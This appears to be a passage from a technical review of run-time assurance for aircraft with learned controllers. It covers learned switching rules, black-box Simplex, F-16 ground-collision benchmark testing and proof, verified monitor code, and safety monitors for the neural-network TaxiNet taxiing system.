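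In the simulated aircraft scenarios, a follower tracked a point behind a leader. The unverified controller was a hand-written tracking law, and the recovery controller was a similar law that did not accelerate to catch up. The table shows the share of time spent under the unverified controller and, in brackets, the shortest time to a violation during the flight, in milliseconds.

| Scenario | Simulation rule | Reachability rule | Learned rule |
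|---|---|---|---|
| Level flight | 69% (122) | 36% (153) | 53% (86) |
| Level flight with an obstacle | 52% (47) | 78% (32) | 53% (194) |
| Three dimensions, with terrain and buildings | 66% (373) | 65% (506) | 89% (639) |
| Four followers | not reported | 54% (0.95) | 47% (212) |

The learned rule clearly beat both alternatives only in the three-dimensional scenario. It took about 4 milliseconds per decision there, compared with 193 for the reachability rule and 361 for the simulation rule. In 100 further flights with random starting conditions, the unverified controller flew 89 per cent of the time under the learned rule and 48 per cent under the reachability rule.

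None of the rules broke a safety limit in any of these aircraft scenarios, but for the learned rule, 100 flights without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3 per cent. The two alternatives were not proper lookahead rules, because the team found the recoverable region too hard to compute and checked predictions against the safety limits instead. The results therefore don't show how much flying time a learned switch gains over a lookahead rule that is known to be safe.

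The only violations in the published results came from a car-following scenario, two under the simulation rule and one under the reachability rule. Miller and colleagues call such failures unsurprising because checking only the safety limits is a weak test. But in this scenario they did check the recoverable region, and by their proof a car that starts there should never violate a limit. Simulation can miss possible paths, which might explain the two violations under the simulation rule. The one under the reachability rule suggests that the car started outside the region or that the software had a fault.

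The conference version is *Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The same team then studied requirements such as "the aircraft must eventually land". The 2023 paper had shown that a best rule may not exist for these, because flying one more circuit under the unverified controller can always earn more reward than landing now. In *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024) look for rules that meet such requirements with certainty and still maximise the expected reward.

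### An unverified part in the safety path

One objection to a learned switch is that it puts an unverified component where run-time assurance needs a verified one. The networks that Miller and colleagues trained have between about 530,000 and 2.1 million weights, and the reasons for distrusting a learned controller apply to them too. The switch and the controller may also fail together, since both are least reliable in states that training rarely visited.

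One reply is to keep the model simple, as Lazarus and colleagues did. Their model is a weighted sum of eight measurements, so an engineer can work out by hand when it will open the parachute. But determining whether the parachute will open in time still requires a model of the drone, the wind and the parachute.

Another option is to train the switch freely and then verify it together with the aircraft and both controllers. Researchers have tried such verification tools on a detailed F-16 model, but adding a learned controller to the loop makes the problem harder, and engineers would have to repeat the verification whenever they retrained the switch or the learned controller.

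The most convincing reply to safety concerns about a learned switch is to back it with a verified reachability check. The switch can trigger a recovery early, but it cannot keep the learned controller active once the check fails. Its mistakes can therefore reduce the learned controller's flying time but not the aircraft's safety. The drawback is that the switch can never allow more flying time than the check does, and gaining that time was the main reason for training it. It could still be useful for choosing among safe options, such as recovering early to save fuel.

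*Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by limiting what the switch can choose. A learned policy selects among quadcopter hover controllers that all share one Lyapunov function. Every controller keeps the quadcopter inside the same region, so any sequence of choices is safe if the model is accurate. This works only because all the controllers are verified, so it would not help with an unverified learned flight controller.

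### Black-box Simplex

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) allows even the recovery controller to be unverified, because a monitor checks each sequence of commands before the aircraft follows it. The mission controller proposes its next command, and the recovery controller adds further commands that should keep the aircraft safe afterwards. The monitor simulates the whole sequence and accepts it only if the aircraft would remain safe indefinitely. It then stores the accepted sequence and carries out the first command. If the sequence is unsafe or the check takes too long, the aircraft continues with the last sequence that passed.

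Whatever either controller proposes, the aircraft therefore always has a safe plan if it starts with one, the monitor is correct and the model is accurate. Miller and colleagues list the method as safe only if every state within the limits is recoverable. That caveat seems mistaken, because each stored sequence must already be safe for all future time.

The aircraft demonstration used a simulated F-16 with 16 state variables. A conventional autopilot sent several aircraft across a circle towards the same central point. For recovery, the team used neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks handle two aircraft at a time, and with three aircraft they let two come within 175 feet of each other. With black-box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the three aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft,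 the minimum distance was 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft followed a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

The check also reduced unnecessary manoeuvring. Four aircraft using the networks alone stayed at least 5,342 feet apart, but with black-box Simplex they came as close as 1,600 feet because they kept much closer to their direct routes.

Computing time is a problem for large groups. A laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time. At that rate, simulating a minute of flight for 15 aircraft, one after another, would take 16 seconds, but the controllers choose a new command every two seconds. The aircraft would stay safe by following their stored plans, but the mission controller would rarely fly them. The F-16 simulations also left out wind and sensor error. Mehmood and colleagues included such errors for a group of seven robots with simple linear motion,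 where computing the reachable sets took about two milliseconds, but they considered the same calculation intractable for large nonlinear systems.

### Recent work on switching

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly kept learning out of the safety decision. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains a policy to choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. An LQR backup overrides the policy if a one-step prediction puts a critical quantity above a threshold. The threshold is low enough that the backup still has full control when it takes over.

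*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) uses optimisation to choose when to switch, weighing the benefit of recovering now against the abruptness of the handover. The optimiser considers only moments when the robot still has a certified recovery, so even a poor choice is not too late.

Most of the newer methods still compute what they can before operation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* argues against running a full reachability analysis during operation because a small onboard computer may not finish in time. Its switch, which assembles the safe region from stored results, took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The switch protected a real ground robot controlled by a neural network trained on examples.

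*Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) comes closest of these studies to a full-size aircraft, simulating an F-18 recovering from upsets. A learned policy supplies part of the command, and a conventional feedback controller corrects its errors. Separate error thresholds turn the switching logic on and off, and engineers can adjust them without retraining the policy.

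All these rules require information about the aircraft's state. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves that better software cannot fully make up for missing information. If a clean wing and an iced one produce the same sensor readings but require opposite decisions, no switching rule can be right in both cases. The designer can accept some error rate, rule out one of the conditions before flight, or allow only commands that are safe in both.

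## Testing and proving recovery on a public F-16 model

Every switching rule relies on a claim that the recovery controller will succeed from a certain set of states. *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues, 2018) provides public simulation code for testing such a claim. In its hardest problem, a diving F-16 must roll its wings level and pull up before it hits the ground. The recovery logic is unrelated to the fielded Auto GCAS, so a crash in the benchmark is not evidence against the real system. The benchmark involves no machine learning, but a designer backing up a learned controller would need the same kind of evidence that the recovery controller works.

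### The model and its recovery autopilot

The model has 16 state variables. Twelve describe the aircraft's motion: airspeed, angle of attack, angle of sideslip, the roll, pitch and yaw angles, the rotation rates about the three axes, and the position north, east and above the ground. One tracks how far the engine lags behind the throttle. The other three belong to the controller, which uses them to remove steady errors in upward acceleration, roll rate and sideways motion.

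An inner controller, built from two linear quadratic regulators, moves the control surfaces. Its gains are calculated for a single flight condition. Designers usually adjust the gains with speed and altitude, but Heidlauf and colleagues left that out to keep the benchmark simple. An outer controller flies the recovery. After a short delay, it rolls the aircraft until the wings are level, pulls 5 g until the nose is above the horizon, and then returns control to the pilot.

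In the standard starting state, the aircraft is at 3,600 feet and 540 feet per second (320 knots), with 45 degrees of bank and its nose 72 degrees below the horizon. A 5-g pull from that dive loses about 1,440 feet of altitude, according to the pull-up formula used earlier for Auto GCAS. That would leave about four seconds for the delay and the roll at constant speed, but the aircraft gains speed in the dive, which cuts the time to roughly three seconds.

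The recovery passes if the altitude never falls below zero and the other variables stay within the range where the model is valid. The test cases vary the starting state, the aircraft or both:

| Case | What varies |
|---|---|
| 3Q | altitude from 3,600 to 3,700 feet; centre of gravity by ±5% |
| 3R | as 3Q, with bank from 0 to 45° |
| 3S | as 3R, with pitch from 72 to 108° below the horizon |
| 3T | as 3S, with centre of gravity by ±25% |
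| 3X, 3Y | six aerodynamic coefficients by ±40% or ±45% |
| 3Z | three of those coefficients by ±55% |

Heidlauf and colleagues also suggest the harder challenge of finding the edge of the recoverable region R as a function of all 16 variables.

### Random sampling

The simplest check is to draw starting states at random and simulate a recovery from each. If the probability of a crash is p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1 per cent and n = 3,000,

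0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0497.

If the true failure probability were 0.1 per cent or more, 3,000 runs in a row would be clean less than 5 per cent of the time, so an engineer who sees this result can put the failure probability below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. After n clean runs, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n.

*Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) reports about 0.08 seconds for each simulated F-16 recovery, so 3,000 runs take about four minutes. A bound of one in a billion needs 3 billion clean runs, which would take one desktop computer nearly eight years, or a thousand of them less than three days. Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than computing time, because nobody has a model of the aircraft that is right to one part in a billion or knows the probabilities of the starting states that precisely.

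The bound holds only for the distribution that the engineer sampled. The 2023 experiments used a starting set from the annual Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems (ARCH) competition. The aircraft starts at 4,040 feet, banked 36 to 51 degrees, with its nose 63 to 72 degrees below the horizon and its heading anywhere in a 45-degree range. The aircraft never crashed in 15,000 random runs, made in 50 batches of 300. This puts the failure probability below 0.02 per cent for starting states spread evenly over those ranges.

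Other methods have nevertheless found crashes in the box. If a learned controller tended to get into trouble in just the few states that lead to them, and one in 20 of its recoveries started there, the recovery would fail 5 per cent of the time. That is 250 times the bound, even with no mistake in the statistics. Sampling the states in which the monitor interrupts the learned controller would be better, but the engineer would have to sample again if retraining changed those states.

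### Searching for a crash

Falsification looks for the worst case directly. For each starting state x₀, the safety margin is the lowest altitude during the recovery:

m(x₀) = min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 15 seconds of altitude(t; x₀).

If m(x₀) is zero or less, the aircraft has crashed. An optimiser simulates a few recoveries, uses their margins to estimate where the margin is smaller, simulates a recovery there, and repeats this until it finds a crash or runs out of simulations. Using the margin makes the search more efficient than using only pass or fail results, because the optimiser can search near a recovery that cleared the ground by 50 feet rather than one that cleared it by 500.

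The 2023 experiments tested OGAN, a method that trains two neural networks during the search. One predicts the margin from the starting state, and the other proposes starting states with a low predicted margin. The table compares OGAN with random sampling and with competition results from different years.

| Method | Simulations allowed per search | Searches that found a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 300 | 0 of 50 |
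| Four programs, 2021 competition | 300 | 0 to 7 of 50 |
| OGAN | 300 | 18 of 50 |
| OGAN | 1,500 | 7 of 10 |
| ATheNA, 2023 competition | 1,500 | 10 of 10 |
| Four methods, 2025 competition | 1,500 | 10 of 10 each |
| Four methods, 2026 competition | 1,500 | 10 of 10 each |

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results. The four methods needed between 46 and 389 simulations on average to find a crash.

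Some of this success depends on human insight. ATheNA lets an engineer add hints to the search, and its hint for the F-16 is to increase the starting bank and steepen the dive, which directs the search toward one corner of the box. The hint leaves out heading, which makes no difference to whether an aircraft hits flat ground in still air. The competition problem therefore has only two variables that matter, and a search over the full state of the aircraft would be much harder.

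It is also unclear whether everyone searched the same model. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists one method that crashed the aircraft on its first simulation in all ten trials. Since a first simulation has no earlier results to learn from, either that method started in the failing corner or its copy of the model crashes far more easily than the one that survived 15,000 random runs. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* warns that different versions of the F-16 model can behave very differently. The competition has a program that independently checks reported failures, but in 2026 it still did not support the F-16.

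One genuine crash shows that the starting set is not entirely inside the recoverable region. The designer must then either shrink the claimed region, which means starting the recovery earlier, or improve the recovery itself. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) also reports that the published autopilot cannot keep the aircraft safe over the benchmark's intended range. It tries to make the recovery safer by adding a neural network that becomes active below a certain altitude and tuning about 1,800 parameters. This might well prevent crashes, but engineers would then have to verify a learned component in the recovery controller.

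### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no crash supports a much weaker conclusion than one that does, because the optimiser may have settled on a starting state that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst of all. The 3/n bound does not apply, because the optimiser chooses each run based on earlier ones, so the runs are not independent. *Towards assurance case evidence generation through search based testing* (2021) points out that this weakness limits the use of falsification in a safety case, and uses the F-16 benchmark to develop guarantees for searches that find nothing.

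Part-X, an algorithm in the ARCH competition, aims to provide such a guarantee. It divides the starting set into smaller boxes, fits a statistical model of the margin in each, and labels the boxes that appear to be entirely safe or entirely failing. It then estimates how much of the set's volume fails. On the F-16, Part-X found no crash in ten trials with a budget of 2,000 simulations, and both ends of its 95 per cent confidence interval for the failing share of the volume were zero.

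That result is hard to accept because, in the same competition, another algorithm from the same team and toolbox found a crash in every trial, after 123 simulations on average. Khandait and colleagues decline to analyse the Part-X bounds in depth, but their table also casts doubt on the bounds for a different problem, a car's automatic gearbox. Part-X found a violation there in all ten trials, yet gave zero as both the lower and upper bound on the failing volume.

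So failing states can exist even where that table shows a bound of zero. This is probably because Part-X counts only the volume of boxes it can label as failing, and a thin region of failures may never fill a box. The bound from random sampling is cruder, but it stays above zero however many runs finish without a failure.

### Proof over a set of starting states

Set-based reachability can rule out failures between the simulated points because it follows the whole starting set at once. For each short time step, the computer calculates an enclosure guaranteed to contain every state the aircraft could reach from the current set, then uses that enclosure as the start of the next step. If every enclosure stays above the ground, every recovery from the starting set succeeds in the model. If an enclosure touches the ground, the result is inconclusive, because it also contains states that the aircraft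 cannot reach.

This excess accumulates. Suppose a calculation covers the 15 seconds of the competition problem in steps of a tenth of a second, starting with altitudes spread over 100 feet. If each step widens the enclosure by 1 per cent, the final spread is about 440 feet, and a proof may still be possible. At 5 per cent per step, the final spread is about 150,000 feet.

The enclosures grow partly because the F-16 model takes its aerodynamic forces from wind-tunnel tables, so its equations change form from one part of a table to the next. Heidlauf and colleagues also provide a smoother version, with polynomials fitted to the tables. The recovery's stages cause a similar problem. When the wings are level in some of the set's states but the aircraft is still rolling in others, the computer must either follow the two groups separately or merge them into a larger enclosure. Such mode changes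 are a standard difficulty and appear in three of the seven problems in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), which compares five reachability programs on nonlinear systems.

Case 3S covers pitch angles from 72 to 108 degrees below the horizon, which includes a vertical dive. The usual equations for roll and yaw angles divide by the cosine of the pitch angle, which is zero when the nose points straight down. A simulation will almost never reach exactly that angle, but an enclosure that contains it has no finite bound. An engineer would have to describe the aircraft's attitude another way before attempting a proof over the whole case.

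Splitting the starting set into small boxes keeps the enclosures tight. The competition problem would need only 135 boxes, each one degree wide in bank and pitch, because heading does not matter. But the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables, as with the grids described earlier, so proving recovery for one small set of dives is a far more modest goal than finding the full boundary of R.

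The competition's falsification reports document crashes and statistical bounds for the F-16, but contain no proof that the recovery works over any set of starting states. *Reachability Analysis Using Dissipation Inequalities For Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2018) applies a set-based method to a simpler fighter model, an F-18 with seven states and cubic polynomial equations. The analysis is near a flight condition where the aircraft is prone to a loss of control known as the falling leaf. The starting set is an ellipsoid around that condition, extending 25 degrees either way in angle of attack and bank, 10 degrees in sideslip and 35 degrees per second in roll rate.

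Those ranges are wide, and the bank range is much wider than the one in the competition's F-16 box. The method computes outer bounds on the states that the F-18 can reach from anywhere in the ellipsoid. But the seven states don't include altitude or airspeed, so the calculation cannot show whether the aircraft would clear the ground.

A system can avoid this calculation if it only has to check whether recovery is possible from the present state. The black-box Simplex design of Mehmood and colleagues does this with the same type of 16-variable F-16 model.

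Even a complete proof for the F-16 benchmark would apply only to its equations. The cases with altered aerodynamic coefficients partly cover the real aircraft, because a proof over the whole ±40 per cent range would hold for any aircraft whose coefficients fall inside it. It would not cover effects that the equations omit. For instance, the model has no sensors or actuators, so its controller always receives the exact state and its control surfaces move instantly.

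### Proving the switching logic

A correct recoverable region is no use if the monitor or the switch is wrong. The proof by Slagel and colleagues covers the logic of the switch but assumes that the recovery controller works from every state claimed as recoverable. The crashes in the F-16 benchmark disprove that assumption over the competition's starting set.

The proof also guarantees less about the return of control than about safety. One rule lets engineers prove that the aircraft stays within its limits on every possible run. Another lets them prove only that at least one possible run brings it back inside the trigger threshold. An aircraft that stayed under its recovery controller indefinitely would satisfy both guarantees.

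A drone-following example from the same work shows how to turn this logic into a threshold for the monitor. An unverified controller flies one drone behind another and must keep the gap above a distance D. The recovery controller brakes the follower. Suppose the follower can fly up to 10 metres per second faster than the leader and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks the gap every half second. The gap can shrink by 5 metres before the next check and by another 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 metres during braking. The monitor must therefore act once the gap is D + 30 metres or less.

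While trying to prove this example safe, the team found that they had to add a requirement. The time between checks must be no longer than the follower needs to brake from its highest speed to its lowest, which is 5 seconds with these figures.

However, the switching condition printed in the paper seems to contain a mistake. With the same figures, it gives a threshold of D + 24.75 metres, and this threshold shrinks as the checks become less frequent, when it should grow. A follower that only just passed one check could then be about 5 metres inside the forbidden distance. The theorem prover works on a separate, machine-readable version, so the proof may be sound. But an engineer who copied the condition from the paper into a monitor would not get the protection that the theorem describes.

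### Proving the monitor's code

Someone still has to turn the switching condition into software. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) deals with monitors written in Copilot, a language NASA uses for experimental vehicles such as drones and rovers. An engineer describes the monitor as a set of formulas over streams of sensor readings. Copilot's compiler translates the formulas into a C program, which calls a trigger function whenever a monitored condition becomes true.

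The compiler could translate a monitor incorrectly. Proving the whole compiler correct would have taken many people several years, so the team built CopilotVerifier, which checks each translated monitor separately. It describes one time step of the Copilot monitor and one step of the C program as logical formulas. It then proves that if the two start a step in matching states and receive the same input, they call the same triggers with the same values and finish in matching states. By induction, they continue to match for as long as they run. The tool also proves either that the C program cannot crash or that it crashes only where the original monitor would. The C program contains no loops or recursion, so every step finishes.

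CopilotVerifier took just under a year to build. Tests on Copilot's own examples soon exposed several bugs in the compiler, some of which produced incorrect C code or unsafe use of memory. In one case, the function that returns the sign of a number should have returned 0 for zero, but the C code returned 1. If a monitor used that function to choose which way to roll, an aircraft with its wings level would get a command to roll. The developers have since fixed the bugs.

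The proof covers the program only up to the call to the trigger function. Engineers write that function separately, and in a run-time assurance system it would be the code that moves the switch. Another compiler also has to turn the C program into instructions for the flight computer, and a bug in that compiler could undo the match.

CopilotVerifier also cannot check whether the engineer wrote the right condition. Scott and colleagues treat that as a separate problem, validation, for which Copilot has other tools. If an engineer entered the drone-following condition as printed, CopilotVerifier could prove that the C program implements it faithfully, but the follower would still brake too late.

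## Aircraft taxiing guided by a camera and a neural network

The F-16 benchmark always gives its controller the exact state of the aircraft. Taxiing by camera is different, because the unverified component is also the one that reports where the aircraft is. TaxiNet is a neural network at the centre of what *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes as an experimental Boeing system for following a centreline. From the images of a camera on the right wing, it estimates the cross-track error p, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error θ, which is the angle between its nose and the centreline in degrees. A handwritten rule then steers the aircraft. In most published studies it is

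steering angle = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

An aircraft 5 metres off the centreline and pointing straight ahead therefore steers 3.7 degrees back towards it. The network and the rule together are the learned controller. Boeing's main requirement, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), was to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Several of the studies simulate a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres per second at Grant County International Airport and use a much looser safety limit, treating the aircraft as off the runway once it is 10 metres from the centreline.

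### Braking before the edge

The recovery controller only has to brake. A stopped aircraft stays where it is, so the recovery ends in an invariant set that needs no further proof. The aircraft is recoverable unless it is so close to the edge, and pointing so far outwards, that it would cross it before stopping. Stopping does create a different hazard if another aircraft is about to land.

In an invented example, an aircraft taxis at 10 metres per second with a heading error of 10 degrees away from the centreline. The brakes take effect after 0.5 seconds and slow it at 2 metres per second squared. It covers 5 metres during the delay and 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 metres while braking. Of those 30 metres, 30 × sin 10° = 5.2 are sideways. With a limit of 10 metres, the monitor must brake by the time the aircraft is 4.8 metres from the centreline. In general, for speed v, delay t, deceleration a, limit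 L and a position error of at most e,

trigger = L − (vt + v²/(2a)) sin θ − e.

The table varies one quantity at a time. In the third row, the learned controller turns the aircraft outwards at 10 degrees per second until the brakes take effect.

| Case | Sideways drift | Trigger, exact position | Trigger, 1 m position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5.2 m | 4.8 m | 3.8 m |
| Speed 5 m/s | 1.5 m | 8.5 m | 7.5 m |
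| Turning outwards during the delay | 7.6 m | 2.4 m | 1.4 m |
| Slippery runway, braking at 1 m/s² | 9.6 m | 0.4 m | none |

In the last case, with a position error of 1 metre, the aircraft may be unrecoverable even when the monitor places it on the centreline. If the true heading error is 13 degrees but the monitor measures it as 10, the aircraft drifts another 1.5 metres.

Coverage requires both an adequate monitor and an adequate recovery controller, but here it depends mostly on the monitor. Slowing down extends the coverage without improving any sensor. For this heading, a position error above 4.8 metres leaves no usable threshold at 10 metres per second, whereas the monitor can tolerate an error of 8.5 metres at 5 metres per second.

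The monitor also can't rely on the network for the aircraft's position. If the network misidentifies a painted line 8 metres to the right as the centreline, it will steer the aircraft onto that line and output a cross-track error of zero. A monitor using that estimate would not intervene.

### Where the network steered off the runway

Researchers found a similar mistake in simulation, but the first formal analysis missed it. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) set out to prove that the network keeps the aircraft on the runway. The network's input is a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers, and nobody can write down which combinations of those numbers look like a runway. The team therefore trained a second network to generate runway images from four numbers: the cross-track error, the heading error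 and two variables for other differences between images, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. They then joined this generator to TaxiNet to form a single network with only four inputs, which existing verification tools could handle.

They divided the range of positions and headings into 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree, and calculated the smallest and largest steering commands possible in each. They used these to find which cells the aircraft could reach from each cell in one step. They marked the cells outside the runway as failures, then repeatedly marked every cell that could lead to a marked one. The unmarked cells are safe, but some marked ones may be safe too, because the calculation overestimates where the aircraft can go.

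The controller was safe from any position on the runway as long as the heading error was fairly small. The inconclusive cells on the runway were near its edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards. For starting positions across the full width of the runway and heading errors up to 10 degrees, the set of reachable states shrank within 16 seconds to a small region near the centreline and stayed there.

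The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues checked this coverage by measuring the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one. Most distances were small, but the training images all came from one 200-metre stretch of one runway. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) refines the calculation by analysing one or two steps of the aircraft's motion together with the network. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) extends it to continuous motion, but both methods still rely on a generator.

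Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, used images from the X-Plane flight simulator. They rendered the view from about a million combinations of position and heading, recorded the neural network's steering command for each, and used Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to find the starting states from which the aircraft would leave the runway. This took about 6.5 hours, while they estimated that simulating a full run from every state would take 67 days.

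When the calculation was repeated with a perfect position estimate, some states near the edge still failed because of the limits of the steering. The network's mistakes caused further failures, mainly where the aircraft was near an edge and facing away from the centreline, so that little of the runway was in the camera's view. Failures were also more common to the right of the centreline, because the camera is on the right wing and has a narrower view of the runway from there.

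Two failures depended on the light. In the morning, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and followed it off the edge. The aircraft stayed on the runway when the researchers painted over the marking in the images, and also at night, when the marking was too dark to mislead the network. Further along, near the left edge, the network steered successfully in the morning but failed at night because the centreline was not clearly visible. Random simulation needed 145 runs on average to find one failure caused by the marking.

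These failures do not contradict the earlier proof. The misleading marking affected runs that started 110 metres along the runway, while Katz and colleagues took their images from a stretch beginning about 300 metres along it. If both teams measured from the same end, the marking was not in the generator's training images. The proof also does not cover noise. *SAVER* (2024) added random noise to every pixel and started the aircraft 5 metres off the centreline with a 10-degree heading error. After 100 metres, or 20 seconds, the aircraft was less than 90 per cent likely to be within 1 metre of the centreline.

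### Collins Aerospace's independent monitors

Collins Aerospace built a run-time assurance system for this task under a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The Collins Aerospace project page lists Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota as partners. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) gives the system two safety requirements: keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway, and minimise unnecessary stops on the runway.

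Three monitors estimate the cross-track error without the neural network. The preferred one adds up velocity measurements from GPS. The second finds the centreline in camera images with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it corrects the GPS monitor's position. The third adds up accelerations from the inertial sensors, starting from the best estimate of the other two, and takes over when both have failed.

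A selector continually picks the monitor with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then predicts the cross-track error and commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. SLOW shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary stops.

The corrections matter because errors in a running total grow. In the braking example, suppose the inertial sensors have a constant sideways error of 0.01 metres per second squared. The position error is then ½ × 0.01 × t², which is half a metre after 10 seconds and 4.5 metres after 30. After 31 seconds it equals the 4.8-metre trigger, so allowing for the error reduces the trigger to zero. At 5 metres per second, the trigger reaches zero after 41 seconds. The inertial monitor can therefore cover a short loss of the other two but not a long taxi.

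One reason an aircraft with a good GPS position still needs the network is that following the centreline takes more accuracy than staying on the runway. A position estimate that is wrong by 2 metres can't keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline, but it can keep it on a runway whose edges are 10 metres away. Cofer asks whether engineers can always find monitors that are easier to verify than the learned component. They can here, because runway lines are simple shapes and satellite navigation exists. However, the camera-based monitor is less independent of the network than the other two monitors are. If it shares the network's camera, glare or dirt can affect both.

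A fourth monitor checks whether the current image resembles the training data. The system uses it to decide when to recover from a temporary SLOW or HALT, and uses the position monitors to decide when to intervene. An error in the fourth monitor could therefore return control too early, but the position monitors would still be active.

The team modelled the system in AADL, a language for describing the components of a system and their connections, and checked assume-guarantee contracts between the components. It generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that they are correct. A tool called Resolute assembled the assurance argument, which depends on the diversity of the monitors, the correctness of the selector and contingency manager, and the choice of contingency actions. The proof can show that the selector picks the monitor with the highest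 stated confidence, but not that the stated confidence is accurate.

For the demonstration, the team deliberately trained networks badly. One, trained only on morning images, had to taxi at four in the afternoon, and another, trained only on afternoon images, had to taxi at noon. Cofer shows the monitors intervening to keep the aircraft safe in both cases, but does not report the number of runs, the distances from the edge or the number of unnecessary stops. The runs show that the parts worked together against a fault the team had chosen. They provide little evidence about the hardest case, in which GPS is unavailable and the camera image is poor.

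### SYSAI, R2U2 and dirt on the lens

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022), a study led from NASA's Ames Research Center, starts from the network's behaviour and combines two tools. SYSAI simulates taxi runs and fits a statistical model to the results. It then chooses the most informative runs to simulate next, especially near the boundary between success and failure, because each run takes about three minutes. R2U2 is a monitor that checks logical rules about how signals change over time.

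SYSAI varied the aircraft's starting position and heading and recorded the largest cross-track error in each run. Almost no runs stayed within 30 feet of the centreline, about half stayed within 40 feet, and all stayed within 50. Runs that started to the left of the centreline did better, as in the reachability studies. An error of 40 feet (12.2 metres) would put the aircraft off the runway in those studies, so either this version of the network was poor or its starting states were harder.

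Time of day strongly affected the success rate, which was satisfactory with the 40-foot limit only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Earlier images were too dark, and in the afternoon the aircraft's shadow fell across the runway. A follow-up paper, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024), explains that the network was trained only on images from 9 a.m. Based on the time-of-day finding, it sets a monitor rule that allows the system to operate only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. That window seems too long, since the same paper reports that performance drops after 2 p.m.

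Other rules allow for brief errors, which the steering can usually correct. One raises an alarm if the aircraft is towards one side of the runway and points further that way for more than 10 seconds. But at 5 metres per second and 10 degrees off the runway's direction, the aircraft drifts 8.7 metres in 10 seconds, and braking after a half-second delay adds 1.5. With a 10-metre limit, even an aircraft that began on the centreline would leave the runway. The rule also uses the network's own estimates of position and heading, so it would not raise an alarm if the network were following the wrong line. It may help detect poor performance, but it could not serve as the safety trigger.

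Camera faults provide the best demonstration of the method. He and colleagues placed a black square on the image to represent dirt or an insect on the lens. The square made no difference in many places, but it could make the system fail in two regions, one near the horizon and one near the front wheel. Their monitor uses conventional software to find the obstruction, compares its position with a map of the risky regions, and signals the switch only if the obstruction stays in one of them for more than a brief period. This should produce fewer false alarms than stopping for every obstruction.

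He and Schumann also analysed images that were too dark or too bright, and a fogged lens. The better of the two networks they compared was more sensitive to dirt in certain places, so their switch changes to the other network when dirt appears there. The second network is not a recovery function in ASTM's terms, because the evidence for it comes from simulation and nobody has verified it. The design keeps a conventional fallback for cases that neither network can handle. Neither study reports how many injected faults the monitor caught or missed, or how often it raised a false alarm.

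### Monitors for unfamiliar images

Rules for dirt and time of day cover only anticipated problems. To catch the rest, researchers have built monitors that look for any input on which the network may fail. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of monitor on the related task of locating the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

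The first monitor checked operating conditions, in this case whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the planned approach. The second compared each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges with the training images. The third rejected values inside the network that were unlike those recorded during correct detections. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen. The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of them by a strict standard. The table gives percentages calculated from the published results.

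| Monitor | Wrong detections rejected | Correct detections rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Network's internal values | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected so many good images that the error rate among the accepted ones barely fell, as the last column shows. The image-statistics monitor did hardly better than rejecting images at random, which would reject equal shares of wrong and correct detections.

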